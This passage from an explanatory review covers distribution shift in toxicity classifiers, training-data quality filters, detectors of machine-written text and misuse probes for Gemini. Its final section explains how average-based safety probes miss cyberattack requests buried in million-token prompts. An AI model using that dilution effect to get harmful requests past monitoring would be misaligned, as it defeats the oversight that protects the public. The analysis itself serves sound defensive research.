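Jigsaw offers no help with moving to another tool and says there is now less demand for a separate toxicity service. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can compare later tools with Perspective. They recorded the date of each score because the service gives no version number.

They also assessed the main alternatives. Detoxify is a free, downloadable classifier, but it was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers only seven languages. The page for one of its models, *unbiased toxic roberta*, includes a warning about possible bias against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI's moderation service is free and has 13 fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the underlying model, so unannounced updates could again be a problem. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that classify text according to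 a written policy. Users can download them and keep one version, but the results depend on how each user words the policy, so researchers would have to publish the wording along with the scores.

Some websites have already moved to general language models. According to one reply in *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, customers now use a language model with instructions suited to each community. Another user found an older model, Gemini Flash 2.0, not good enough for their forum and was advised to try a newer one.

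Hartmann and colleagues give no error rates by dialect for any of the replacements, so their assessment doesn't show whether language models used as judges work for the people whose tweets the older classifiers misjudged. Language models may well understand African American English better than a classifier from 2018 did, but existing labels can't be used to test this. A model that matched the 2019 tweet labels would repeat those raters' mistakes, and one that matched the archived scores would repeat Perspective's. A fair test needs new labels from people who know the dialect, and enough harmless tweets in each dialect to compare false-positive rates.

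## Filters for training data: from model texts to the whole web

Most developers who train language models screen web pages for quality as well as toxicity. Their quality filter is a classifier meant to keep informative, well-written pages and drop spam, adverts and gibberish. Quality filters often remove around 90% of the text they score, more than the strictest toxicity filter that Welbl and colleagues tried. Nobody has labelled billions of pages as good or bad, so developers have to take their labels from somewhere else.

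### From admired texts to a cut-off

Most training collections start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) drew a pool of 200 billion documents from it. One program extracts the text from each page's code, simple rules remove pages that are repetitive or in the wrong language, and another program deletes near-copies. The quality filter usually comes last.

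To train the filter, developers use a collection they admire, such as Wikipedia or published books, as the positive examples and a random sample of web pages as the negative ones. The classifier learns to tell which set a text came from. It then scores every page in the crawl, and the developers keep those above a cut-off, often the top 10%. Li and colleagues trained their classifier on about 400,000 documents, half from each set.

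The label in this training set is "comes from the admired collection". The developers want to know whether a page will improve their model, and they use this label as a proxy. A classifier can predict the label very well but be bad at predicting which pages will improve the model, and an ordinary test on held-out documents measures only how well it predicts the label.

### School newspapers and GPT-3's filter

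In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the training-data filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, from OpenAI's description. The positive examples were Wikipedia, books and web articles that Reddit users had recommended. The rebuilt filter distinguished these from ordinary web pages with 91.7% accuracy. The researchers then used it to score 910,000 articles that 1,410 US high-school newspapers had published between 2010 and 2019. Developers have since moved to other filters, so the results don't describe current practice, but the study is a clear example of a stand-in label affecting some writers more than others.

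For 968 of the schools, the researchers compared the average score with census data and school statistics. The table shows the difference each factor made with the others held constant, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Difference between schools | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Entirely urban county instead of entirely rural | +6.9 |
| 10 percentage points more local adults with a degree | +0.6 |
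| Local home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public school instead of private | +1.5 |

Most of these effects are small, and the model used to estimate them explains only 14% of the variation between schools. But together they add up: a school in an entirely urban county, with four times as many students, homes four times as expensive and 30 percentage points more graduates nearby, would score about 12 points higher than a school in an entirely rural county.

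Subject matter made a bigger difference. Compared with opinion pieces about food, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Pieces that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. The comparison between schools did not adjust for subject, so some of the gap between urban and rural schools may come from what the students chose to write about.

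Nobody rated the articles, so the study does not show how many good ones scored badly. Instead, Gururangan and colleagues compared the filter with other standards of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sites got similar scores. Scores for essays from an English-language exam had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on which question the student had answered. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning non-fiction and novels, and even lower than amateur fan fiction. OpenAI had not designed the filter to detect truth or literary merit, though the words "high quality" could easily lead a reader to assume that it had.

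### Ratings from a language model

Newer filters often learn from a language model's ratings of pages instead of the pages' origin. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a well-known example, a classifier used to filter a 15-trillion-token web collection. The pages it rated as educational make up FineWeb-Edu. Developers still use this dataset, and *EngGPT2* (2026) lists it among the training data for a new model.

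FineWeb's developers had Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, rate how useful each of 460,000 pages would be for teaching schoolchildren. Points add up. A page gets one point for some basic information on an educational topic and a second for covering more of it, even in a disorganised way. It gets a third if it is coherent and introduces ideas from the school curriculum, a fourth if it resembles a textbook chapter, and a fifth if it is outstanding. Llama 3 writes a short justification and then the total, so each label is a whole number from 0 to 5.

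Running Llama 3 on the whole collection would have cost too much, so the developers trained a small classifier to predict its ratings. They trained the classifier on 410,000 ratings and tested it on the rest. They rounded its scores to whole numbers and kept pages that scored 3 or more, a total of 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9% of the collection.

The filter uses a page's usefulness to schoolchildren as a proxy for its usefulness in training a model, and Llama 3's rating as a proxy for a teacher's. The classifier's F1 of 82% measures only how well it reproduces Llama 3's ratings. The rated pages all came from a single crawl in 2024, but the classifier then scored 96 crawls, so the 82% does not measure its performance on the older pages.

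### Educational content or Wikipedia's style

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (May 2026), Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how much such scores depend on presentation. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles. The model was told to keep every fact, add none and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions of each page with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia. The last column shows the share of pages that failed the threshold of 3 before rewriting and passed it afterwards.

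| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Newly above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

(The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu.) Six pages in a hundred is a large share for a classifier that normally keeps only about 9% of the text. Rewriting raised the score of one page, which contained a customer's notes on tea with chocolate chips, from 0.52 to 2.76. That rounds to 3, so the rewritten version would have entered the training set. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers checked.

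Some of the rise may be deserved, since clear organisation earns points on the rating scale. The researchers had Qwen rewrite the pages only in Wikipedia's style, so the rise could also come from a language model's polish rather than Wikipedia's format. Neither point explains the result for the tea page, which is not teaching material in any style. The study measures only pages that pass when they should not. Good explanations written as rough notes or chats presumably lose points for the same reason, but nobody has counted them.

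To find out where the errors came from, three master's students rated each of 100 documents on the original scale. Their ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1's. The researchers had picked the documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap could well be smaller on ordinary pages. Still, the gap suggests that the classifier learned part of its leniency from Llama 3.1's ratings.

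### What filtering gains

Developers use these filters because models trained on the filtered pages score better. Li and colleagues showed this in 2024 by training the same model in the same way on different data. The table gives average scores on 22 tests, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Each filter kept the top 10% of pages.

| Admired texts used to train the filter | Score |
|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, and popular Reddit explanations | 41.0 |
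| Wikipedia, books and recommended web articles, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Recommended web articles | 34.7 |

A web collection cleaned with simple rules and no quality classifier scored 36.9 at the same scale. The starting pages differed slightly, but filtering for resemblance to Wikipedia seems to have been worse than using no classifier. With the best filter and longer training, a model with seven billion parameters got 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. A slightly larger version of Llama 3 got 66% with 6.6 times as much computation. *The FineWeb Datasets* also reports gains from its educational filter, including a rise from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

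Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality were of limited value in choosing training data. This weakens the obvious objection to the tea example, because a page that no teacher would use might still help a model learn. An expert's rating, like a classifier's score, could be a stand-in for how much a page helps.

The gains may also come from benchmark questions that have leaked onto the web. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, found that quality filters tend to give these questions very high scores, so filtering can increase their share of the training data. Li and colleagues had checked for this on two benchmarks by deleting the overlapping questions they could find from the training data and training again. The MMLU score went from 51.8 to 52.7, so leaked questions probably do not explain the gain from filtering on that benchmark.

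The best filter also depends on what the developers measure. Godey and colleagues built a filter that rated accuracy, clarity and grammar instead of educational value. Their models wrote better prose, as judged by another language model, but did worse on benchmarks than most models of similar size.

The advantage may also shrink as training grows. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a sample of 670 million tokens and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest models did better with most of the filters. Models with at least 330 million parameters predicted text best when trained on the whole sample, provided they went over it enough times. For a pool the size of Li and colleagues', Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on everything could become better at about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, nearly ten million times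 as many as Li and colleagues used to train their main model. Filtering therefore still makes sense, but the discarded pages evidently contain something a model can learn from.

### What the filters select for

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025; first released as *The data-quality illusion*) tested developers' common assumption that a filter works by finding pages like the admired ones. If that were right, a model trained on the top-scoring pages should become better at predicting the admired texts. Stricter filtering usually raised accuracy on an easy set of ARC questions, but the models often became worse at predicting the admired texts. With two of the admired collections, the strictest filters gave worse results than no filter.

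The reason lies in what the classifier computes. Let a(x) be how common a kind of text x is in the admired collection, and w(x) how common it is on the web. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of both gives the score

score(x) = a(x) / (a(x) + w(x))

Suppose news reports make up 10% of the admired collection and 5% of the web, while worked exercises make up 1% of the collection and 0.1% of the web. News reports then score 0.67 and worked exercises 0.91, so the filter ranks the exercises higher even though the collection contains ten times as many news reports. The score reflects how much more common a kind of text is in the collection than on the web, so a text can score high without being typical of the collection.

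Filtering out text that is common on the web can be useful, because much of it is junk. Nait Saada and colleagues built a large collection by filtering, then used it as the example of good text to filter the web again. A model trained on the result scored 53.8%, while one trained on the collection itself scored 50.1%. They conclude that the filters work mainly by removing bad text.

They also proposed a stricter test of quality: training on better data should improve a model's predictions even on the worse data. When they damaged pages by scrambling the words, the cleaner sets mostly passed this test, but pages ranked by a quality filter did not. The researchers suggest that the filter's scores reflect something closer to style or subject than to quality, which fits the Wikipedia-style results. Their models were small, with at most 1.3 billion parameters, so the pattern could differ in larger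 ones. Most of the accuracy results also come from one benchmark.

### Other languages, code and machine-written text

Many languages have too few high-quality texts to train a filter, so developers may use one trained on other languages. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained a filter on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it on French web pages. A model trained on the pages it kept averaged 41.5% on French benchmarks, compared with 40.9% for a filter trained on French and 39.5% for no filter. Changing the random sample used to train a filter could move the French result by 0.8 points, so the Nordic and French filters performed about equally well.

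This reuse succeeded, though the reason is uncertain. The admired texts in every language included similar material, such as exam questions and instructions with answers, and Turki and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have learned their shared formatting. A filter trained on Spanish, Italian and other relatives of French produced a ranking of French pages that was less similar to the French filter's. The researchers suspect that similar grammar interfered, but that filter also used a different set of admired texts, which could equally be the cause.

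The ranking carried over better than the scores. The Nordic filter scored nine out of ten French pages below 0.027, so a threshold of 0.5 would have removed nearly all of them. Keeping a fixed share of the pages avoids this problem, but the best share varies by language. With a filter trained on many languages, keeping 15% of French pages worked better than keeping 10%, while for Arabic, keeping 56% worked better than keeping either 10% or 20%.

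A change in how software extracts the text can matter as much as a change of language. In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025) had people label 50 Arabic pages from Common Crawl's ready-made text, which includes menus and adverts, and 50 that a more careful program had extracted. On the ready-made text, two of their three filters were 94% and 92% accurate but had an F1 of 0, because they found none of the good pages. There can have been at most three good pages, since the 94% accurate filter made only three errors. The third filter was 92% accurate on the carefully extracted text and 56% accurate on the ready-made text.

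AlOtaibi and colleagues also rebuilt the educational filter for Arabic, using Qwen 2.5 to rate 100,000 Arabic pages. The model gave lower ratings when the instructions were in Arabic than in English. The new filter raised the average benchmark score from 34.0% to 34.7%, about twice the typical variation between training runs. For Romanian, *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) describes a precaution that takes little work. People rated 50 Romanian pages by hand, and the researchers used these and 50 translated English pages to choose which language model should rate the rest. Strict filtering can help even where text is limited. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that training up to seven times on a small, strictly filtered German collection worked better than training once on a larger one.

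There is less evidence about code because developers tend to add it separately instead of relying on a prose filter. Li and colleagues found that models trained on their filtered pages were weaker at code and mathematics, so they added specialised collections for both. *EngGPT2* used a separate classifier for mathematics data, trained on ratings of logical reasoning and step-by-step solutions.

Machine-written text is harder to assess. In *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generated training text in Indian languages, quality classifiers flagged only 3.4% of the output. The developers say a key limitation is that the classifiers depend on training data from particular domains. The text may have been good, or the classifiers may have passed it because it was fluent. Qwen's version of the tea notes suggests that the second explanation is worth checking.

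### Good scores with whole groups missing

Suppose a crawl has a million pages, of which 200,000 would be useful for training. A filter keeps 100,000 pages, and 80,000 of them are useful. This raises the useful share from 20% to 80%, which will probably improve the model trained on the kept pages. Now suppose the filter rejected all 10,000 useful pages that came from small-town newspapers. Precision is still 80% and overall recall is still 40%, but recall for those newspapers is zero. The model's benchmark score will hardly drop unless some of the questions depend on information found only in those newspapers.

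Tests on the right texts can reveal such losses. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that the educational filter increased the share of pages on education and history and reduced the share on business, law, entertainment and travel. The model trained on filtered text was better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers than the model trained without that filter, but worse at predicting Reddit posts and tweets in African American English. Toxicity filters also made models worse at this dialect. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that quality filters often exclude communities and topics.

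Whether this counts as mislabelling depends on what the model is for. A developer building a science tutor can leave out travel pages, but people ask a general assistant about all kinds of subjects. Gururangan and colleagues argue that no collection of text is truly general-purpose and that developers should document what they exclude and why.

### Why few people read the discarded pages

FineWeb-Edu's filter discarded nearly 14 trillion tokens, far too many for anyone to read, so researchers look at samples, usually small ones. Turki and colleagues, for example, inspected the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring pages for each filter, and the 20 that moved furthest up or down the ranking. Such a check mostly misses pages just below the cut-off, where mistakes are likely to be common. Outsiders often can't check at all, because many companies don't publish their training data.

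Developers usually judge a filter by training a model on the pages it kept and running benchmarks, which also leaves out the discarded pages. To learn how useful those pages were, they would have to train another model on them, at extra cost and without getting a product from it.

FineWeb's developers checked deleted text once, for a step that removed duplicates rather than for a quality filter. The step had deleted 90% of the text in one old crawl. They trained one model on the text they had kept and another on the text they had deleted, and the model trained on the deleted text did better. When they read samples of both, they found more adverts and lists of keywords in the text they had kept, so they changed the procedure. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) had two annotators read sentences that toxicity filters had flagged, and the annotators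 would have kept 88.5% of them.

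## Detectors of machine-written text: when the old threshold no longer fits

Developers of a detector for machine-written text know who wrote every training example, so the labels are nearly free of error, whereas nobody can say for certain which web pages are good enough to train on. The developers collect texts by people, ideally from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and have language models write others. Teachers and admissions offices then use the detectors on many other kinds of writing, where a mistake can mean accusing an honest student of cheating.

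### Limiting false accusations

Many detectors are ordinary text classifiers, made by fine-tuning a small language model such as RoBERTa to score each text from 0 (human) to 1 (machine). Others measure how predictable a text is to a language model, because machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing. Both kinds need a threshold.

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written. A detector that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the honest essays would flag 80 guilty students and 9 innocent ones. If the false-positive rate were 10%, it would flag 90 innocent students. Users therefore usually want a very low false-positive rate, even if the detector misses a lot of machine text. Binoculars, an open detector, has two recommended thresholds, one for accuracy and one for few false positives, according to *People who frequently use ChatGPT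 for writing tasks* (2025).

Researchers often measure a detector by setting the threshold at the score that only 1% of human texts exceed, then reporting the share of machine texts above it. This share is the detection rate at 1% false positives.

A detector can have a high AUC (the chance that a random machine text outscores a random human one) and still detect few machine texts when the threshold is set to flag only 1% of human texts. Suppose 2% of human texts score above every machine text, and the other 98% score below every machine text. The AUC is 0.98, but any threshold that only 1% of human texts exceed is also above every machine text, so the detection rate is zero.

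### Nine domains for training, one for testing

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on MAGE, a benchmark of 437,000 texts from ten domains, such as Reddit debates, Yelp reviews and BBC news. The machine texts were written by 27 language models. They then repeated the training ten times, each time leaving out a different domain and testing on it. The same language models appeared in training and testing, so only the kind of text changed.

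| Test texts | AUC | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Domains seen in training | 0.982 | 80.1% |
| Unseen domain, average of ten | 0.934 | 58.8% |
| Unseen domain, best (Reddit debates) | 0.987 | 86.6% |
| Unseen domain, worst (BBC news) | 0.825 | 27.4% |

An AUC of 0.934 looks only slightly worse than 0.982, but the detector missed twice as much machine text.

Moving to a different benchmark usually hurt detection more, because the machine-written text also came from different language models. Besides MAGE, the benchmarks were a set of peer reviews of research papers, FAID (student theses and paper abstracts) and MIRAGE (five domains, including human texts that a model had polished or rewritten). Each table cell gives the AUC, then the detection rate at 1% false positives.

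| Trained on | Peer reviews | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 1.000, 99.9% | 0.533, 3.4% | 0.785, 34.0% | 0.752, 26.2% |
| MAGE | 0.931, 52.9% | 0.982, 80.1% | 0.718, 3.8% | 0.787, 24.2% |
| FAID | 0.949, 83.2% | 0.551, 3.5% | 0.997, 92.4% | 0.828, 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 0.995, 89.1% | 0.605, 11.9% | 0.920, 4.2% | 0.976, 78.4% |

The detector trained on MIRAGE had an AUC of 0.920 on FAID but caught only 4.2% of the machine texts. Results depended heavily on the target dataset. Every detector ranked the peer reviews well, but none trained on other data did well on MAGE. Detectors trained on three benchmarks together reached an AUC of at most 0.61 on MAGE.

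The MAGE detector transferred well to one new dataset, HC3, which contains answers to questions by people and by an early ChatGPT. It had an AUC of 0.988 and a detection rate of 89.6%, better than on the unseen domains in its own benchmark. This may be because early ChatGPT answers are easy to recognise.

### How the scores moved past the threshold

Shen and colleagues pooled 10,000 texts, half of them written by people, from the ten left-out domains. Of the detectors' scores, 99.4% were at most 0.05 or at least 0.95. But 3,019 of the 5,000 human texts, or 60.4%, scored 0.95 or more. Anyone who treated such a score as near certainty would have wrongly labeled most of the human texts as machine-written.

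This can happen even with a good AUC, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. In the invented example below, every raw score (the total before the sigmoid) is 7 points higher in the new domain.

| Writer | Familiar domain: raw | Familiar domain: final | New domain: raw | New domain: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | −8 | 0.0003 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Human | −7 | 0.0009 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Human | −4 | 0.02 | 3 | 0.953 |
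| Human | −3 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.982 |
| Human | −2 | 0.12 | 5 | 0.993 |
| Machine | 3 | 0.953 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| Machine | 4 | 0.982 | 11 | 0.99998 |
| Machine | 6 | 0.998 | 13 | 0.999998 |

The detector scores every machine text above every human text in both domains, so the AUC is 1 in each. A threshold of 0.95 flags no human texts in the familiar domain but three out of five in the new one. A threshold of 0.999 would separate the new texts correctly, but choosing it requires some texts from the new domain that are known to be human-written or machine-written.

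In the real test, the ranking also got somewhat worse, with an AUC of 0.934. If the human texts that scored below 0.95 all ranked below the machine texts, the other human texts still scored below a random machine text about 89% of the time. The reason the scores rose is less clear. The detector may have learned what human writing looks like in nine domains and treated anything else as machine-written.

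The 58.8% detection rate also flatters the detector, because Shen and colleagues had already corrected its threshold for each new domain, using labelled test texts from that domain to set the 1% threshold. A user who kept a threshold of 0.95 would catch nearly all the machine text but would also make all those false accusations.

### Repairing the detector with a few labels

Shen and colleagues then tried adapting the detector with ten human and ten machine texts from the new domain. They first trained a small set of extra weights on the nine familiar domains so that a few training steps could adjust them to a new one. The detection rate rose from 58.8% to 62.5% on average but fell in three of the ten domains.

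Combining the two detectors worked better. If p is the original detector's score and q the adapted one's, the combined score is

wp + (1 − w)q, where w = 2|p − 0.5|

The original score has more weight in the combined score when it is close to 0 or 1. A human text with p = 0.97 and q = 0.2 gets a combined score of about 0.92, while the score of a machine text with p = 0.9999 hardly changes, so the gap between them widens. Combining the scores raised the average detection rate to 69.0%. Detection improved in nine of the ten domains, although the paper reports gains in all ten; its table shows a small loss in one.

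That recovers about half of the loss. The researchers picked this formula after comparing several on the same ten domains, so it might help less on other domains. In the HC3 test, adapting with 50 labeled texts of each kind worked no better than adapting with five.

### The same failure in fake-news detection

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular collection of about 21,000 Reuters articles and 23,000 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Researchers use it to train classifiers that label articles real or fake, and they usually report an F1 above 0.98. F1 is calculated as

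F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Verma's best word-based classifier had an F1 of 0.99 when the test articles were a random sample of the collection. Verma then trained it on some topics, including Reuters' US politics coverage, and tested it on others, including Reuters' world news. F1 fell to 0.81, while AUC fell only from 0.9995 to 0.987. The classifier still found 95% of the fake articles, but precision dropped from 99% to 70%.

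Verma attributes most of the fall to the lower prevalence of fake articles, which made up 46% of the first test and 12% of the second. With prevalence restored to 46%, F1 was 0.94. But the false-positive rate had also risen, from 0.6% to about 5.5%. The table shows the effect of each change separately. Its top right figure comes from the precision formula given earlier.

| F1 | 46% fake | 12% fake |
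|---|---|---|
| Error rates on familiar topics | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Error rates on unseen topics | 0.94 | 0.81 |

Neither change does much harm alone. Together they are costly, because extra false positives matter more when genuine articles greatly outnumber fake ones.

DistilBERT, a small language model, did slightly better than the word-based classifier on the random test but far worse on unseen topics, where its F1 was 0.26. Its AUC there was still 0.965, but it labelled about 77% of the genuine articles fake. The best possible threshold would have raised its F1 to 0.80. Verma had also checked the model on held-out articles from the training topics, but its F1 on those was 0.9995, so that check did not reveal the problem.

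The classifiers' scores barely fell on later articles. The word-based classifier's F1 was 0.98, or 0.99 with prevalence matched, and DistilBERT's was 0.99. The articles mostly date from 2016 and 2017, and the publishers' house styles hardly changed in that time. The classifiers seem to have learned style, since the strongest signs of a genuine article included "said" and the names of weekdays. A test on newer documents would therefore not have revealed the problem.

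A new threshold can't help if the classifier also ranks documents poorly. Verma tested the same types of model on LIAR, a set of short political statements rated by fact-checkers, and their AUC was only 0.54 to 0.57. None was as accurate as labeling every statement real. The statements average 18 words, so their short length may explain some of the failure.

### Essays by non-native speakers

The best-known evidence of false accusations comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which appeared the spring after ChatGPT's release. The study tested seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese forum for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as machine-written. All seven flagged the same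 18 TOEFL essays.

Those 18 were unusually predictable to a language model, which suggested that limited vocabulary was the cause. The share of TOEFL essays flagged fell to 12% after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the wording, and the share of American essays flagged rose to 57% after ChatGPT simplified them. But the samples were small, the two groups differed in age and task, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, which was already an old model.

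Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, repeated the comparison in Czech and found no systematic bias against non-native writers in three types of detector. Non-native Czech was less predictable than native Czech, probably because learners made more grammatical errors. The kind of document mattered much more than whether the writer was a native speaker. Their simplest detector wrongly flagged 1% of human texts from its own source, 9% of essays by non-native speakers, 6% of essays by native schoolchildren, and 80% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

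Commercial detectors have done much better in recent tests. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8% of applicants from before ChatGPT and Pangram 0.3%, even though each applicant had submitted several essays and one flagged essay was enough to flag the applicant. The researchers found no higher rate for international applicants. These results depend on strict settings, which the researchers chose after comparing error rates on the pre-ChatGPT essays. When they also counted GPTZero's less confident labels and its "mixed" label, the error rate per essay rose about tenfold.

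In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither detector mistook any of 200 human texts from a public benchmark for machine-written text, though a detector with a true error rate of 1% could easily get the same result. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which many universities use, has said its detector's errors differ significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words.

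*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 free detectors on documents that non-native writers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022. With a threshold of 0.5 for every detector, false-positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a method based on word predictability. The detector released with MAGE wrongly flagged 16.7% of the documents. The 100% rate mostly means that 0.5 was the wrong threshold for that method. The study had no native writers for comparison, so it can't show whether the detectors are biased against non-native writers. One of its authors works for the editing company.

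A detector can also correctly identify AI editing that the rules allow. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged none of the original research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but flagged 64% of abstracts from the same period after a language model had lightly edited them. GPTZero flagged 38% of the edited abstracts. A university that bans all AI help would want those flags, while one that allows language correction would count them as false accusations. This difference in what counts as a violation is a concept shift, and resetting the threshold doesn't settle which rule applies.

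### Accused students

In November 2024, a professor at Adelphi University in New York reported a first-year student, Orion Newby, after Turnitin gave his essay an AI score of 100%. Newby, who is autistic and had help from a university tutor, denied using AI to write it. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both classified it as human-written. The university upheld the finding and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

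In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber (2026), a trial judge, annulled the finding in January 2026, mainly on procedural grounds, and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. The professor had later sent an email that undermined the accusation, the university had ignored the other detectors' results and denied Newby an adviser, and the official who issued the decision also handled the appeal. The ruling doesn't decide who wrote the essay or whether Turnitin's detector works, although CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court had found he did not use AI.

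The case cost the family more than $100,000, according to Dagens PS's *Skolan sade att jag AI-fuskade*, a Swedish report based on an interview in The Times. The report calls the ruling the first known win of its kind and says that Vanderbilt, Yale and Johns Hopkins don't let teachers use detectors as evidence against students. Some students succeed without going to court. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, October 2026) reports that a University of Houston-Downtown student successfully appealed an F for suspected AI use.

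Without detectors, teachers have to judge for themselves, and they can also be wrong. According to The Independent's *University of Michigan student accused of using AI for college papers sues*, a student with obsessive-compulsive disorder is suing the university over an accusation that she used AI. Her lawyers say the accusation rested heavily on an instructor's impression of her style and on comparisons with AI text generated from her own outlines. In the admissions study, Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each, and the officers' AUC was 0.70. The researchers treated GPTZero's labels as the right answers, so the officers' true AUC could be somewhat higher or lower.

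## Misuse detectors: from short prompts to very long ones

Detectors of machine-written text lost accuracy when the topic or the kind of writing changed. A classifier can also miss something in a very long text that it would catch in a short one. AI companies face this problem when they screen the prompts people send to language models. A request for help with a cyberattack may be a single sentence, or it may come with hundreds of thousands of words of computer code.

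In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how prompt length affects such screening. They built classifiers to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. They trained most of the classifiers on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens.

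### How a probe works

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at each layer. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input instead of the text. The model already computes them to answer the prompt, so a probe adds very little work. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check every prompt.

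The simplest probe multiplies each token's activations by a set of learned weights, which gives one score per token, and averages the scores:

prompt score = (s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub> + … + s<sub>n</sub>) / n

Here s<sub>1</sub> is the score of the first token and n is the number of tokens. If the average is above a threshold, the system flags the prompt. An attention probe also averages, but it learns to give some tokens more weight than others.

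### Short prompts for training, long ones for testing

Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the training attacks, which were 1,928 short prompts, all under 10,000 tokens. The harmless examples were mostly ordinary Gemini traffic with personal details removed. The researchers also used harmless security questions because these look a lot like attacks. An example is a request to explain how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax happened.

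The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers started each harmless prompt with an ordinary coding question, had Gemini list public code repositories on related subjects, and added code from those repositories until the prompt was close to the model's length limit. They made the long attacks in much the same way, starting from harmful requests not in the other datasets. Real users' long prompts may look different from these constructed ones.

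A harmful request is still harmful with a codebase attached, so this is covariate shift.

The probe that averages over tokens missed 13.7% of the short attacks and 99.1% of the long ones. The attention probe missed 10.0% and 87.9%. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the two probes would have missed 229 and 203.

The first probe flagged 0.5% of 812 long harmless prompts and the attention probe flagged none, so neither would have caused much trouble for ordinary users. A company that judged its detector by users' complaints would have seen no problem with the attention probe.

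### Why the average loses the attack

Suppose an attack takes up 20 tokens that score +10 each, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is

(20 × 10 − 80 × 1) / 100 = +1.2

and the system flags the prompt. In a prompt of a million tokens, it is

(20 × 10 − 999,980 × 1) / 1,000,000 = −0.9998

The probe scores the 20 tokens exactly as before, but the other tokens now outweigh them in the average. In this example, the average falls to zero when the prompt is only 220 tokens long. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help. A million harmless tokens average −1, and including the 20 tokens raises that only to −0.9998. The threshold would have to fall between those two values, and harmless prompts surely differ from one another by far more than that.

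Attention delays the problem without removing it. The attention probe gives each token a second score, a, and uses softmax, the function that office-document classifiers use for their confidence, to turn these into weights. If a is 5 for the attack tokens and 0 for the rest, the attack gets 97% of the weight in the 100-token prompt and the average rises to +9.7. In the million-token prompt it gets 0.3% of the weight, and the average is −0.97. (Kramár and colleagues write at one point that attention probes flag too many long prompts, but their own results show the opposite.)

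### How a combined score hid the failure

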